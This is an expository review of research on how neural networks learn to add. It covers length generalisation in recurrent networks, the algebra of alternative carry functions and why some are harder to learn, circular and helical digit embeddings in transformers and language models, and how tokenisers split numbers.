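A network can also score well on ten-digit numbers and still get rare sums wrong. Base 5 has about 95 trillion pairs of ten-digit numbers, so any test covers only a sample, and a carry travels from the first column to the tenth in about one random pair in a million. The Neural GPU is an earlier network that applies the same small operation across a grid of memory cells. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), models trained on 20-digit numbers added more than 99% of much longer random pairs correctly, but failed when a carry had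 to travel many steps.

### Numbers as quantities

The small GRU's success depends on receiving numbers as digits. Turcu and Fatehi (2024), in *Computational journey from numerical cognition to arithmetic ability*, instead gave recurrent networks each number as a single quantity, so that 40 was a signal ten times as strong as 4. In the task, which came from experiments with honeybees, the network received two numbers, lost access to them, and then had to choose which of two new numbers was their sum.

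The networks did well on new examples from the training range, but their accuracy fell considerably outside it. Training them explicitly to produce the sum helped, but even the best of these networks could not add accurately on the test sets. Larger networks did worse, which suggests overfitting.

Turcu and Fatehi give two reasons why their networks failed to generalise. The networks learned the statistics of the training data without learning to add, and the activity of their units had an upper limit, as in real neurons, so they could not represent arbitrarily large numbers. Networks with linear units did learn to add and generalised very well, but only by letting their activity grow without limit. Turcu and Fatehi suggest the carry method as one solution. When a network adds digit by digit, a larger number takes more steps but doesn't produce a stronger signal, and each step presents one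 of the same 200 cases.

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) makes a general version of this point. It calls a quantity a *coordinate* if longer inputs keep giving it new values, as they do for a position or a running total. A learner whose answers depend on a coordinate can fit any set of short examples and still go wrong on longer ones, because the short examples don't constrain its answers at the new values. A learner that uses only a finite set of symbols and states has only finitely many possible rules. Each wrong rule fails on some input of finite length, so testing all inputs up to some fixed length rules out every wrong rule.

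### Why three columns can be enough

We can work out how many digits are enough for column addition from a standard result about finite-state machines. If two machines with p and q states ever give different outputs, they do so on some input of at most p + q − 1 steps. Column addition has two states. Since 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, a learner with two states that adds every pair of three-digit numbers correctly must add numbers of any length correctly.

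A learner with more states can also represent false rules. With six states, for example, it can track both the carry and the number of columns so far, add the first three columns correctly and write 0 from then on. It would make no errors on Dawes and colleagues' training set but would fail at the fourth column. Their GRU has continuous memory units, so it could distinguish far more than six states. Its success on longer numbers means that training favoured the simple rule, although false rules also fit the data.

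van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied how this can happen. Their network read a string of 0s and 1s and had to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, a rule that also needs one bit of memory. They trained a recurrent network with 100 units on all strings of up to ten symbols and found that it could be correct on strings of 10,000.

The network's memory was recorded after every string during training, and two strings were counted as one state if the memory was the same. At first each string had its own state, which amounts to memorising the data. States began to merge once the training error reached zero. When the number of states became finite, the network became accurate at all lengths at the same time.

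The merging comes from the network's continuity. Suppose two strings should lead to the same later answers, and the network already handles one of them correctly. Moving the other string's memory closer to the first string's memory also moves its answers towards the correct ones, so gradient descent pulls the two memories together. In column addition, 8 + 6 and 9 + 7 need different digits in their own column but should have the same effect on later columns, so their memories could merge in this way. Van Rossem and Saxe did not test addition, but they obtained similar results on randomly generated finite-state tasks.

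In their approximate theory, two strings merge only if they require the same answers after every continuation in the training data and

C < N·G^(n − m)

Here N measures the amount of training data, G is the factor (below 1) by which the untrained network shrinks differences at each step, m is the length of the shorter string, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant. More data makes the condition easier to meet, and so do smaller starting weights when m is greater than n. In the experiments, accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from chance to perfect with more data or smaller starting weights, although every network had fitted its training set. These experiments directly measured how the number of examples affects length generalisation, which the addition experiment did not.

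### A two-unit adder worked by hand

Continuous memory can also drift. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) proposes that recurrent models fail on long inputs when their memory reaches states that did not occur in training. To add reliably, the network must therefore return to nearly the same two states, however many columns it has processed.

Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, proved that a network with only two memory units can do this for binary numbers. He trained the network by gradient descent and then simplified its weights slightly by hand. At each column, it receives two bits. Let S be the number of 1s among them, and let z be a signal from the previous column, which starts at 0. The two memory units compute

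h1 = tanh(0.25·S + z − 0.7)

h2 = tanh(−2.25·S − 8.75·z + 3.5)

where tanh is a smooth function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network writes a 1 if the score 4·h1 + h2 + 1 is positive and a 0 otherwise. The signal for the next column is z = −0.4·h1 − 0.25·h2.

| 1s in the column (S) | z before | Score | Bit written | z after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.01 |
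| 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 1 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.55 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.52 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.22 |

The network adds binary numbers correctly. It represents the carry with a signal that is near 0 when there is no carry and between about 0.2 and 0.3 when the carry is 1. Anselmi proves that the network's states always stay within separate zones, so small deviations do not build up and the network works for numbers of any length.

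Anselmi also varied the size of the training set. Training succeeded with all 256 sums of four-bit numbers, with the 64 sums of three-bit numbers, and with the 16 sums of two-bit numbers (0 to 3). One run with 256 sums took 8,717 passes through the data. A run with 16 sums took 302,834 passes, and Anselmi had to alternate gradient descent with adjustments to single weights. He also used a loss function that stops raising the network's confidence once it is high enough and lowers it if it gets too high. So 16 sums can be enough, but because the training method changed along with the data, these runs do not show how difficulty depends on the number of sums alone.

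### How short can the training sums be?

*NCPU* (2026) trained a grid of cells, all following one learned local rule, to add short numbers. Models trained on sums of three or more bits got at least 98% of the bits right at every width up to eight. The paper suggests, without testing it directly, that two-bit sums are too short for training because a carry never passes through a middle column. Anselmi's two-bit sums may have been long enough because they end with an extra column of zeros, which lets a carry both enter and leave the second column.

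He and Wu trained a GRU with an external memory on binary addition in a harder format that a finite-state machine cannot handle. All their networks fitted the training data. Those trained on sums of up to ten symbols learned a false rule that worked on short sums but failed on longer ones, with more errors in the higher bits. Those trained on sums of up to twenty symbols added 99.2% to 100% of pairs of 100-bit numbers exactly. Ordinary LSTMs in the same study extrapolated only on tasks that a finite-state machine can solve. Column addition is one of these tasks when the digits arrive in pairs.

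Other recurrent networks also have trouble with this format. In *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets* (2015), networks received two binary numbers one after the other and stored them in stacks, a kind of memory in which the last item in is the first out. They trained on pairs of numbers with fewer than 20 bits in total and could generalise to pairs with up to 60 bits, but some runs overfitted.

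### Learning from the steps as well as the answers

Some networks need far fewer examples when they can observe the steps of a calculation. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) wrote a program that adds two numbers by moving from cell to cell on a grid. They recorded *traces* of every symbol the program read or wrote and every move it made. The network learned to predict the program's next action from these traces, without access to the program's internal states.

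The network's memory is a vector h, and each symbol x has its own matrix A[x]. Reading a symbol multiplies the memory by that matrix:

h_new = A[x]·h

The network applies the same matrices at every step, so it also shares weights over time. The best networks were trained on 20 traces of binary addition or 225 of decimal addition, using numbers of at most three digits. They made no errors on numbers of 3,850 binary or 2,450 decimal digits, beyond which the researchers ran out of computer memory. The tests included numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 999…9, which had exposed weaknesses in the Neural GPU.

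The follow-up, *Differentiable Exact Learning*, needed only 25 training traces for 5,000-digit sums in binary and 250 in decimal. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of 9s takes about 50 million correct actions in a row. An ordinary recurrent network and a GRU also added 5,000-digit binary numbers after training on 25 traces, so the result does not depend on the multiplication rule above.

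The researchers also constructed a false rule for binary addition that reproduces every trace for numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It needs 14 states, while the correct program needs 11. Some of their networks had enough capacity to represent the false rule, yet five of six configurations in one set of larger networks still generalised to 5,000 digits. Gradient descent therefore seems to favour the general rule here, as it did in Dawes and colleagues' experiment. The researchers leave open why this happens and how reliably.

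These example counts are not directly comparable with Dawes and colleagues' 15,625 sums. A trace of a three-digit addition contains up to 70 actions, each a training signal, whereas a sum in the GRU experiment provides three answer digits. The traces also show the network where to look next, which the interleaved format provides through its order.

A small set of sums can also produce an exact adder without traces. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) used all 400 pairs of numbers up to 20, written in binary with only the answers as targets, and selected the network with the shortest description. In this network, one unit adds the two bits and the carry, another halves the total and rounds down to get the new carry, and the output is the total minus twice the new carry. The paper proves that this network correctly adds numbers of any length.

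## Are some versions of the carry easier to learn than others?

Strings of digits can add like whole numbers even when we carry something other than 1. In base 3 we could carry 2 instead, and in larger bases we could carry different values for different pairs of digits. Dawes and colleagues trained their small GRU on every such variant in bases 3, 4 and 5. It learned some far better than others, and they attribute the difference mainly to symmetry. But the variants that break the symmetry also have more complicated tables, which could explain some or all of the gap.

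### The condition on a carry function

A carry function f takes two digits and gives the value to carry. Digits add modulo the base b here, so in base 10 the digits 7 and 8 add to 5. Dawes and colleagues compute each column, starting from the units, as

d_j = n_j + m_j

s_j = d_j + c_j

c_(j+1) = f(n_j, m_j) + f(d_j, c_j)

where n_j and m_j are the digits in column j, d_j is their sum, s_j is the digit of the answer, and c_j is the incoming carry, which is 0 in the units column. The outgoing carry has two parts because we add the two digits first and the incoming carry second. For the ordinary carry, f(n, m) is 1 if n + m is at least b and 0 otherwise. If a base-10 column has 4, 5 and an incoming 1, then f(4, 5) = 0 and f(9, 1) = 1, so we carry 1.

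The associativity of addition is its shift symmetry in another form, because adding x before or after the rest of the sum makes no difference. For two-digit numbers, the column rule is associative exactly when

f(n, m) + f(n + m, p) = f(m, p) + f(n, m + p)

for all digits n, m and p. Mathematicians call a function with this property a *cocycle*. In plain words, when we add three digits, the total carried must not depend on which two we add first. *Digital Finite Group Theory* (2026) gives a one-line proof for the ordinary carry: both sides equal the number of whole b's in n + m + p. For 7, 8 and 6, the total is 21, and we carry 2 in either order.

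### Three ways to count in base 3

Base 3 has three carry functions that work for two-digit numbers. The table shows the two digits that represent each number from 0 to 8 under each function. After 8, counting returns to 0.

| Number | Ordinary carry | Carrying 2 | Carrying 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 01 | 02 | 01 |
| 2 | 02 | 01 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 11 | 22 | 11 |
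| 5 | 12 | 21 | 22 |
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| 8 | 22 | 11 | 02 |

The function in the "Carrying 2" column is the ordinary carry with the digits 1 and 2 swapped. It carries 2 for the digit pairs 1 + 1, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, and nothing otherwise. For example, we write 5 + 2 as 21 + 01. In the units column, 1 + 1 = 2 with a carry of 2, and in the next column, 2 + 0 + 2 = 1, so the answer is 12, which represents 7. With the ordinary carry, the same sum is 12 + 02 = 21, which is what we get by swapping every 1 and 2 in 21 + 01 = 12.

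The function in the last column carries 1 for 1 + 1 and 2 for 2 + 2. It is the carry in *balanced ternary*, where the symbol 2 stands for −1, so a carry of 2 means carrying −1. The number two is written 12 because 3 − 1 = 2. No relabelling of the three symbols turns this function into the ordinary carry, whose only nonzero value is 1.

### Where the 144 functions come from

We can find every such function by changing the amounts that the symbols stand for. In the units column, the symbol n may stand for n plus any multiple of b, say n + b·t(n), while 0 still stands for 0. Changing the amounts in this way adds

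t(n) + t(m) − t(n + m)

to the carry. Mathematicians call this expression a *coboundary*. In balanced ternary, t(1) = 0 and t(2) = −1, so the carry for 1 + 1 rises from 0 to 1.

Each of the b − 1 nonzero digits has b possible values of t, so there are b^(b−1) choices. Adding kn to every t(n), with the same k for all n, leaves the carry unchanged because the changes cancel. Each carry function therefore comes from b different choices, which leaves b^(b−2) functions for two-digit numbers.

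| Base | Carry functions | Functions that always carry the same nonzero value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 5 | 125 | 4 |

Dawes and colleagues call the functions in the last column *single-value*. The value carried can be any u that shares no factor with the base, and each function is the ordinary carry after relabelling every digit n as u·n. Diaconis, Shao and Soundararajan (2013) prove a converse for prime bases in *Carries, group theory, and additive combinatorics*. If a set of digits needs only two carry values, including 0, it must be the usual set up to a multiplication and a shift. If we choose the amounts at random, we almost always need all b values.

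### What goes wrong at the third digit

A carry function that works for two-digit numbers may fail for longer ones. For example, the base-4 symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3 can stand for 0, 1, 2 and 7. We then write 1 + 2 with the symbol 3, which is worth 7, so the carry must subtract the extra 4. Two-digit numbers in base 4 wrap around to 0 after 15, so subtracting 4 is the same as adding 12, or three 4s. We therefore write 3 and carry 3.

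With three digits, the 3 is carried into a column where the symbol 3 should be worth 7 × 4 = 28. 28 and 12 differ by 16, which matters for three-digit numbers but not for two-digit ones. Dawes and colleagues give an example in which this function makes (001 + 002) + 003 = 322 but 001 + (002 + 003) = 022. The two results differ only in the first digit.

Balanced digits avoid the problem. In base 4, the symbols stand for −1, 0, 1 and 2. The carry is always −1, 0 or 1, and each of these is a digit with the right value in the next column, so the method is ordinary signed arithmetic and works at any length. Dawes and colleagues leave open which functions with several carry values are associative at every length, but by this argument the balanced ones are. Diaconis and colleagues trace signed digits to John Colson in 1726 and prove that balanced digits need the fewest carries of any choice of digits.

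### Three measures of a carry function

Dawes and colleagues describe each function by its *carry tables*. The table at depth k has a row and a column for every k-digit number, and each entry is the value carried out of the k-th column. In base 3, the table at depth 2 is nine by nine.

Their measure of complexity is the *box-counting dimension* of the borders between regions of the table with different carries. A smooth border has dimension 1, and a border that becomes more ragged at every scale has a higher one. If N entries lie on the border, the estimate at depth k is

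log N / log b^k

In base 3 at depth 2, the ordinary carry occurs when the two numbers add up to 9 or more. The border consists of the eight entries where they add up to exactly 9, from 1 + 8 to 8 + 1, and the estimate is log 8 / log 9 = 0.946. At depth 4 it is log 80 / log 81 = 0.997, and it approaches 1 as the depth grows.

*Carry frequency* is the fraction of nonzero entries in the tables, averaged over the columns of the sum. *Associativity fraction* is the share of random triples of numbers for which (n + m) + p equals n + (m + p).

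At depth 4, the functions fall into three groups. Single-value functions have a dimension close to 1 and are always associative. The *low-dimensional* functions carry several values but have a dimension between 1.25 and 1.5. They were associative in every test up to depth 4, and they carry even less often than the single-value functions. The remaining functions, which we can call *irregular*, have more ragged borders, carry more often and are not always associative. In base 4, the groups look like this:

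| Group | Functions | Digit pairs that cause a carry | Carry values in use, counting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-value | 2 | 6 of 16 | 2 |
| Low-dimensional (balanced digits) | 2 | 4 of 16 | 3 |
| Irregular | 12 | 7 to 9 of 16 | 4 |

The only low-dimensional function in base 3 is balanced ternary, and it shows a weakness of the dimension measure. Dawes and colleagues take the lowest value over several orderings of the digits, but all of them begin with 0. If we list the balanced digits from lowest to highest, as −1, 0, 1, the table has straight borders at every depth, and its dimension is 1. Their higher figure comes from the order of the rows and columns, and a network that receives one-hot digits has no such order in its input.

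### What the networks learned

Dawes and colleagues trained their GRU the same way on each of the 144 functions and recorded its best accuracy on six-digit numbers. They then computed Spearman rank correlations, which compare two orderings and range from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

| Measure | Rank correlation with best six-digit accuracy |
|---|---|
| Box-counting dimension | −0.872 |
| Carry frequency | −0.656 |
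| Associativity fraction | 0.887 |

The networks learned single-value functions best, low-dimensional functions next and irregular functions worst. The gaps between the groups widened as the test numbers grew from three digits to ten. LSTMs showed the same grouping. As a further check, Dawes and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each record of accuracy over training and measured learning by the curve's height and midpoint. The fit failed for about 15% of the records, which they left out.

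The equal success of the single-value functions is expected. With one-hot inputs and outputs, relabelling the digits only reorders the network's input and output entries, and the set of all three-digit pairs stays the same. Li and colleagues showed for fully connected networks that, with random starting weights and Adam, the order of the entries makes no difference on average. Networks trained on relabelled versions of one function must therefore do equally well apart from chance. If the digits are instead represented by vectors that encode their order, the functions need not be equally easy to learn.

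Relabelling also turns irregular functions into other irregular functions with the same three measures. The 144 functions are relabellings of only 43 distinct tasks (two in base 3, eight in base 4 and 33 in base 5), so the correlations rest on fewer independent cases than there are points.

Differences between the three groups explain only part of the correlations. We can count a function as low-dimensional if its digits stand for consecutive values on both sides of 0, such as −2 to 2 or −1 to 3 in base 5, or if it is a relabelling of such a function. That gives eight single-value functions, nine low-dimensional ones and 127 irregular ones. If accuracy varied at random within each group, the rank correlation would be only about 0.3, so accuracy must also correlate with the measures among the irregular functions, nearly all of which are in base 5.

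Carry frequency illustrates why such correlations are weak evidence about causes. Overall, functions that carry more often are harder to learn. Among the single-value and low-dimensional functions, Dawes and colleagues found the opposite, and they suggest that frequent carries give the network more practice. But all single-value functions in a given base carry equally often. According to Diaconis and colleagues, the ordinary carry in base b occurs for a fraction 1/2 − 1/(2b) of digit pairs, which is 33% in base 3, 37.5% in base 4 and 40% in base 5. The trend among single-value functions can therefore only reflect differences between bases, and larger bases also came with more training sums and larger networks.

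### Symmetry or simplicity?

Dawes and colleagues write that complex functions are naturally harder for a network, and also that the most associative functions are learned best, which could explain why people carry 1. The experiment does not separate these explanations well, because the irregular functions are both less associative and more complex.

All 144 functions share one symmetry. Each uses the same rule in every column, with a finite set of carry values, so appending a zero to both numbers moves the answer one column to the left. A recurrent network's weight sharing suits all of them. The irregular functions lack only the further symmetry of associativity, which a network does not need to extend the column rule to longer numbers.

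The networks learned the low-dimensional functions less well than the single-value functions, although both were equally associative in every test. Associativity can't explain that gap, but the number of carry values can, because balanced digits need three and the ordinary carry needs two.

An irregular carry function also needs more memory within a column. After reading one digit, the network must remember how the incoming carry and that digit affect the rest of the column. In base 5, the ordinary carry leaves six possibilities, because the running total is between 0 and 5. Balanced digits leave seven, from −3 to 3. One irregular carry function comes from letting the symbols 0 to 4 stand for 0, 1, 7, 18 and 24, in two-digit numbers that return to 0 after 24. It uses all five carry values and leaves 13 possibilities. The network has five memory units in every case, so with this function it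 must represent about twice as many distinct states with the same number of units.

Lack of evidence in the training data is a less likely cause. With five carry values, the base-5 column table has 125 entries, compared with 50 for the ordinary carry, but there are 15,625 training sums. In base 4, three-digit sums cover every table entry for 14 of the 16 functions. For the other two, one carry value first appears in the third column, so the training sums never show what should be carried after it.

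The merging of memories that van Rossem and Saxe observed fits the simplicity explanation. Two strings merge only if they require the same later answers, as all 103,460 merged pairs in their parity experiment did. With the ordinary carry, every history of a sum falls into one of two classes once a column is finished, so a larger share of pairs can merge than with five carry values, which give five classes. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results on random finite-state tasks, which generally have no group structure, so a rule can be learnable from short examples without being associative.

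The two explanations also overlap, because associativity makes a compact method possible, which would explain why the symmetry helps. If the digits stand for real quantities at every length, the network can add them and keep only a running total. For an irregular function, no consistent quantities exist beyond a certain length, so the network has to learn more of the table case by case.

### Do networks prefer simple rules?

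An explanation based on simplicity needs evidence that networks favour simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews such evidence for functions that map bit strings to yes or no. When researchers draw a network's weights at random, functions with a short description turn up far more often than complex ones. The paper also reports that this preference breaks down for some choices of activation function and weight scale, though people rarely use them in practice.

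How simple a function is depends on how we describe it, as balanced ternary showed. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that any method of prediction favours simple functions under *some* measure of description length, so saying only that networks prefer simplicity explains little. The experiments it discusses measure simplicity by how well a compression program can shorten a function's table of outputs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that classical learning theory proves a link between generalisation and the simplicity of a whole class of models, but that no such proof yet exists for the simplicity of an individual network. To explain the carry results without circularity, we have to choose the measure of simplicity before looking at the accuracies. Two such measures are the number of carry values and the number of possibilities within a column.

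The number of states in a rule does not always predict how well networks learn it. *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025) trained recurrent networks on 27 finite-state rules about infinite sequences. All but two of the networks generalised perfectly or nearly so to new kinds of input, and their accuracy showed no significant correlation with the number of states (r = 0.115, p = 0.567). Networks trained on rules with more states had larger weights (r = 0.880). Because nearly every network succeeded, accuracy varied too little to reveal much about the effect of the number of states, so this is weak evidence against the simplicity account of the carry results. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) found that networks learned a five-state grammar better than some smaller ones. It suggests that a language's entropy, roughly how much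 information it takes to specify which strings belong, matters more than its number of states.

Ordinary training also does not always find the simplest correct rule. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work with LSTMs on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. Training with the usual penalties on large weights did not lead to the correct rule, even when small adjustments could have reached a perfect solution. Only a score that counted the length of the network's description was lowest at the correct solution. A recurrent network's preference for the ordinary carry may therefore depend on details such as its size and starting weights.

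Dawes (2025) later trained simple recurrent networks with 4b memory units, four times as many as in the GRU study, on the ordinary carry in bases 3 to 10. All of them reached nearly perfect accuracy on a sample of six-digit sums. The vectors they learned for the digits lay in order of value close to a helix that rises steadily through one turn. Its circular part suits addition modulo b, and the rise could help to track when a total passes the base, although Dawes has not tested whether the networks use the helix this way. He plans to extend the study to the other carry functions. If the irregular ones became easy to learn in base 5 with 20 memory units, a shortage of memory would explain their earlier difficulty better than the missing symmetry does.

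A simple function that breaks associativity would be an even more direct test. Suppose that in base 10 we write the last digit of each column's total as usual but carry 1 as soon as the total reaches 9. The carry still takes only two values, and its table is as regular as the ordinary one. But (4 + 5) + 0 is now 19 + 0 = 29, while 4 + (5 + 0) is 4 + 5 = 19. If networks learned this rule as easily as ordinary addition, associativity would not be what makes a carry learnable. Dawes and colleagues tested only functions that meet the cocycle condition, so their results don't show whether associativity matters.

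The opposite approach is to give the network a preference for associativity itself. *Open Problem* (Huh, 2026) proposes studying this by hiding entries in a group's operation table and training a network to fill them in. Huh reports that networks of a particular design, which represent each element by a matrix, tend towards exactly associative tables when training also favours *flat* solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. He distinguishes this preference from the more familiar bias towards small weights or few dimensions. It is still not known how many entries such a network needs to guarantee that it recovers the whole table.

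## Does it matter which vectors or tokens stand for the digits?

A network that receives one-hot digits learns the base-5 carries of 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally easily, because relabelling the digits only reorders its inputs and outputs. Dawes and colleagues also trained their small GRU with an ordinal encoding, in which digits closer in value have more similar vectors. With this encoding, two of the four carries were easier to learn than the other two, although the sums and the network were the same.

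### Digits that resemble their neighbours

To make the ordinal vectors, the researchers spread the single 1 of each one-hot vector over the entries around it. The digit 1 changed from (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05), and the digit 2 became (0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.05). The spreading wraps around, so the digits form a ring on which 0 is as close to 4 as to 1. The dot product of two different digits' vectors is about 0.22 if they are neighbours on the ring and 0.11 if they are not, whereas with one-hot vectors it is always zero.

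A second set of vectors used the ring 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, which comes from counting in twos. The network learned the carries of 1 and 4 faster with the first ring, and the carries of 2 and 3 faster with the second.

The theorem on invariant learners explains why there were two groups. It implies that a network learns two tasks equally easily on average if neither its inputs nor its training distinguishes between them. Relabelling every digit n as 2n turns the carry of 1 into the carry of 2. With ordinal vectors, it also separates neighbours: 0 and 1 become 0 and 2, and their dot product drops from 0.22 to 0.11. Reordering the entries of the vectors cannot change a dot product, so the relabelling is no longer just a reordering, and the network can learn one carry faster than the other. Relabelling n as 4n only reverses the ring, because 4n equals −n modulo 5, so neighbours stay neighbours. The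 carries of 1 and 4 must therefore still be equally easy on average, and so must the carries of 2 and 3.

The theorem allows the groups to differ in speed but does not predict which is faster. The carry table may explain the difference. With the ordinary carry, the digit n causes a carry with n of its five possible partners, so the rows for 0 and 1 differ in one entry and the rows for 0 and 3 differ in three. The rows of neighbouring digits differ in a total of 8 entries around the ring 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and 12 around the ring 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. Digits with similar vectors therefore produce the same carry more often on the first ring. The digit sum modulo 5 has the same pattern on both rings, so it cannot account for the difference.

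Dawes and colleagues suggest that the order of the digits helps explain why people carry 1. Vectors arranged along a line, with 0 and 4 at opposite ends, could separate a carry of 1 from a carry of 4, which their ring cannot do.

### Circles and helices

Most networks turn each symbol into a vector of trainable numbers, called its embedding, so they can work out an arrangement of the digits for themselves. In modular addition the arrangement is often a circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart small transformers that had learned this task and found that they add by rotation. On a clock with p = 12, each number x sits at an angle of 30x degrees. The number 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Their angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network can do this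 with products of coordinates, since

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

and a similar formula gives the sine. The researchers confirmed the method by deleting parts of the network's Fourier components and observing the effect on its answers.

According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), these transformers used between three and eight circles with different frequencies. The extra circles probably help the network tell numbers apart. With p = 113, neighboring numbers on a single circle are only about three degrees apart, but each circle arranges them in a different order, so two numbers that are close on one are usually far apart on another. On each circle, adding k rotates all the numbers by the same angle, which is the shift symmetry of addition. Hwang and Park argue that the symmetry forces this shape, because if the numbers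 lie on a continuous loop and their addition is commutative and associative, the loop must be a closed helix.

Ordinary whole numbers do not wrap around, so a network also needs to represent their size. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the vector for a number a as a combination of nine functions: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The result is a generalised helix, with one straight direction and four circles. The circle with period 2 separates even from odd numbers, and the circle with period 10 gives the last digit.

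Tracing the sum through one of the models, GPT-J, showed that attention in layers 9 to 14 copies the helices for a and b to the last position. Fully connected layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into the answer.

In the small recurrent adders of the previous section, the one-turn helix accounts for about 88% of the variation among the ten base-10 digit vectors (R² = 0.883).

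### What a good fit proves

A one-turn helix uses three functions (a cosine, a sine and a straight line), so it can pass exactly through any three vectors. A perfect fit in base 3 would therefore not be evidence that the network arranges the digits in a helix. The R² of 0.883 in base 10 is informative, because ten random vectors would give less than a third on average. In most bases, the helix also fitted better with the digits in order than shuffled. But the fit does not show that the network uses the helix to add. Testing that would require altering the vectors to see whether the sums go wrong.

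Kantamneni and Tegmark ran that kind of test on the language models. They gave GPT-J a problem such as 27 + 15, replaced its internal vector for 27 with one for 61, and measured how much the model's score for the answer to 61 + 15 rose. They then repeated the test with approximations of the replacement vector.

| Replacement vector | Largest rise in the answer's score |
|---|---|
| The model's own vector | 8.34 |
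| Helix with nine functions | 7.21 |
| Circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| Best nine-dimensional summary of the vectors (PCA) | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

Removing the helix from the model's vectors damaged its addition about as much as removing the whole vectors. This is strong evidence that the models use the information on the helix to add. The helix did worse than PCA on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder, so the vectors probably have structure beyond the helix.

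Even a test of this kind does not identify the method of calculation, because several methods can use the same circle. Besides the rotation method, called the Clock, Kantamneni and Tegmark mention the Pizza, which Zhong and colleagues found in 2023. The Pizza starts by averaging the two points on the circle. Their midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum of their angles, or directly opposite, so it also carries information about the sum. Changing the training settings can switch a network from one method to the other.

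A Fourier analysis of the vectors is even weaker evidence. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained several networks of about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The Fourier spectra of the number vectors had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every network. A spike at period 10 means that the average vector depends on the number's last digit. But when the researchers used a linear classifier to predict the last digit, it scored 85 on the transformer's vectors and about 0 on an LSTM's, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, although the LSTM had the larger spike. The LSTM's vectors varied so much among numbers with the same last digit that the ten groups overlapped.

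Fu and colleagues prove that a linear classifier needs such a spike to beat chance, but that it can still perform near chance however large the spike is. Even the counts of how often each number occurs in the text have spikes. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how often each number normally occurs, the spikes remained but the classifier did no better than chance.

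The arrangement also affects how quickly a network learns to add. The transformer trained on the original text learned six- and nine-digit addition much faster than the one trained on the scrambled text. An earlier paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), reports that models trained to add from scratch were less accurate than pretrained ones, and that giving them the pretrained number vectors made them as accurate.

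### How tokenisers cut numbers

A program called a tokeniser splits a language model's input text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models use a separate token for each digit. Newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits.

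Three-digit tokens turn decimal addition into addition in base 1,000, so the shared column rule from the earlier sections has 1,000 × 1,000 × 2 cases.

| Base | Cases in the shared column rule | Columns in a 12-digit decimal number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 40 |
| 10 | 200 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 4 |

A larger base makes numbers shorter but gives the addition rule more cases. With three-digit tokens, each token of the answer is the sum of two tokens and a carry, modulo 1,000, which gives two million cases. A network does not have to learn these separately if its vectors for 0 to 999 lie on suitable circles, and Fu and colleagues found that training on addition can produce such circles. They trained transformers from scratch on sums of up to nine digits using three-digit tokens, and a linear classifier could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from the vectors.

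When sums never exceeded 999, every number fitted into one token, no sum wrapped around, and the circles did not form reliably. With one optimiser, one of two runs generalised after a delay and the other never did. Such sums are equally consistent with addition modulo 1,000 and modulo 1,111, so they do not favour a circle of either size.

The direction in which digits are grouped also matters. *IGC* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so a token's place value depends on the length of the whole number. For example, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 12345670 becomes 123, 456 and 70. The token 456 stands for 4,560 in the first number and 45,600 in the second. If each digit is its own token, appending a zero to both numbers in an addition only shifts the answer by one column. If digits are grouped from the left, the extra zero changes the last token and the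 place value of all the others.

The problem is worst when a sum has more digits than the numbers added. For example, 5,000,000 + 6,000,000 enters the model as 500, 000, 0 and 600, 000, 0, but the answer is 110, 000, 00, whose groups don't line up by place value with those in the question. In *Tokenization counts* (2024), a model of that period fell to 8.25% accuracy on such sums when digits were grouped from the left. The number of carries made little difference, which suggests that the grouping, not the arithmetic, caused the errors.

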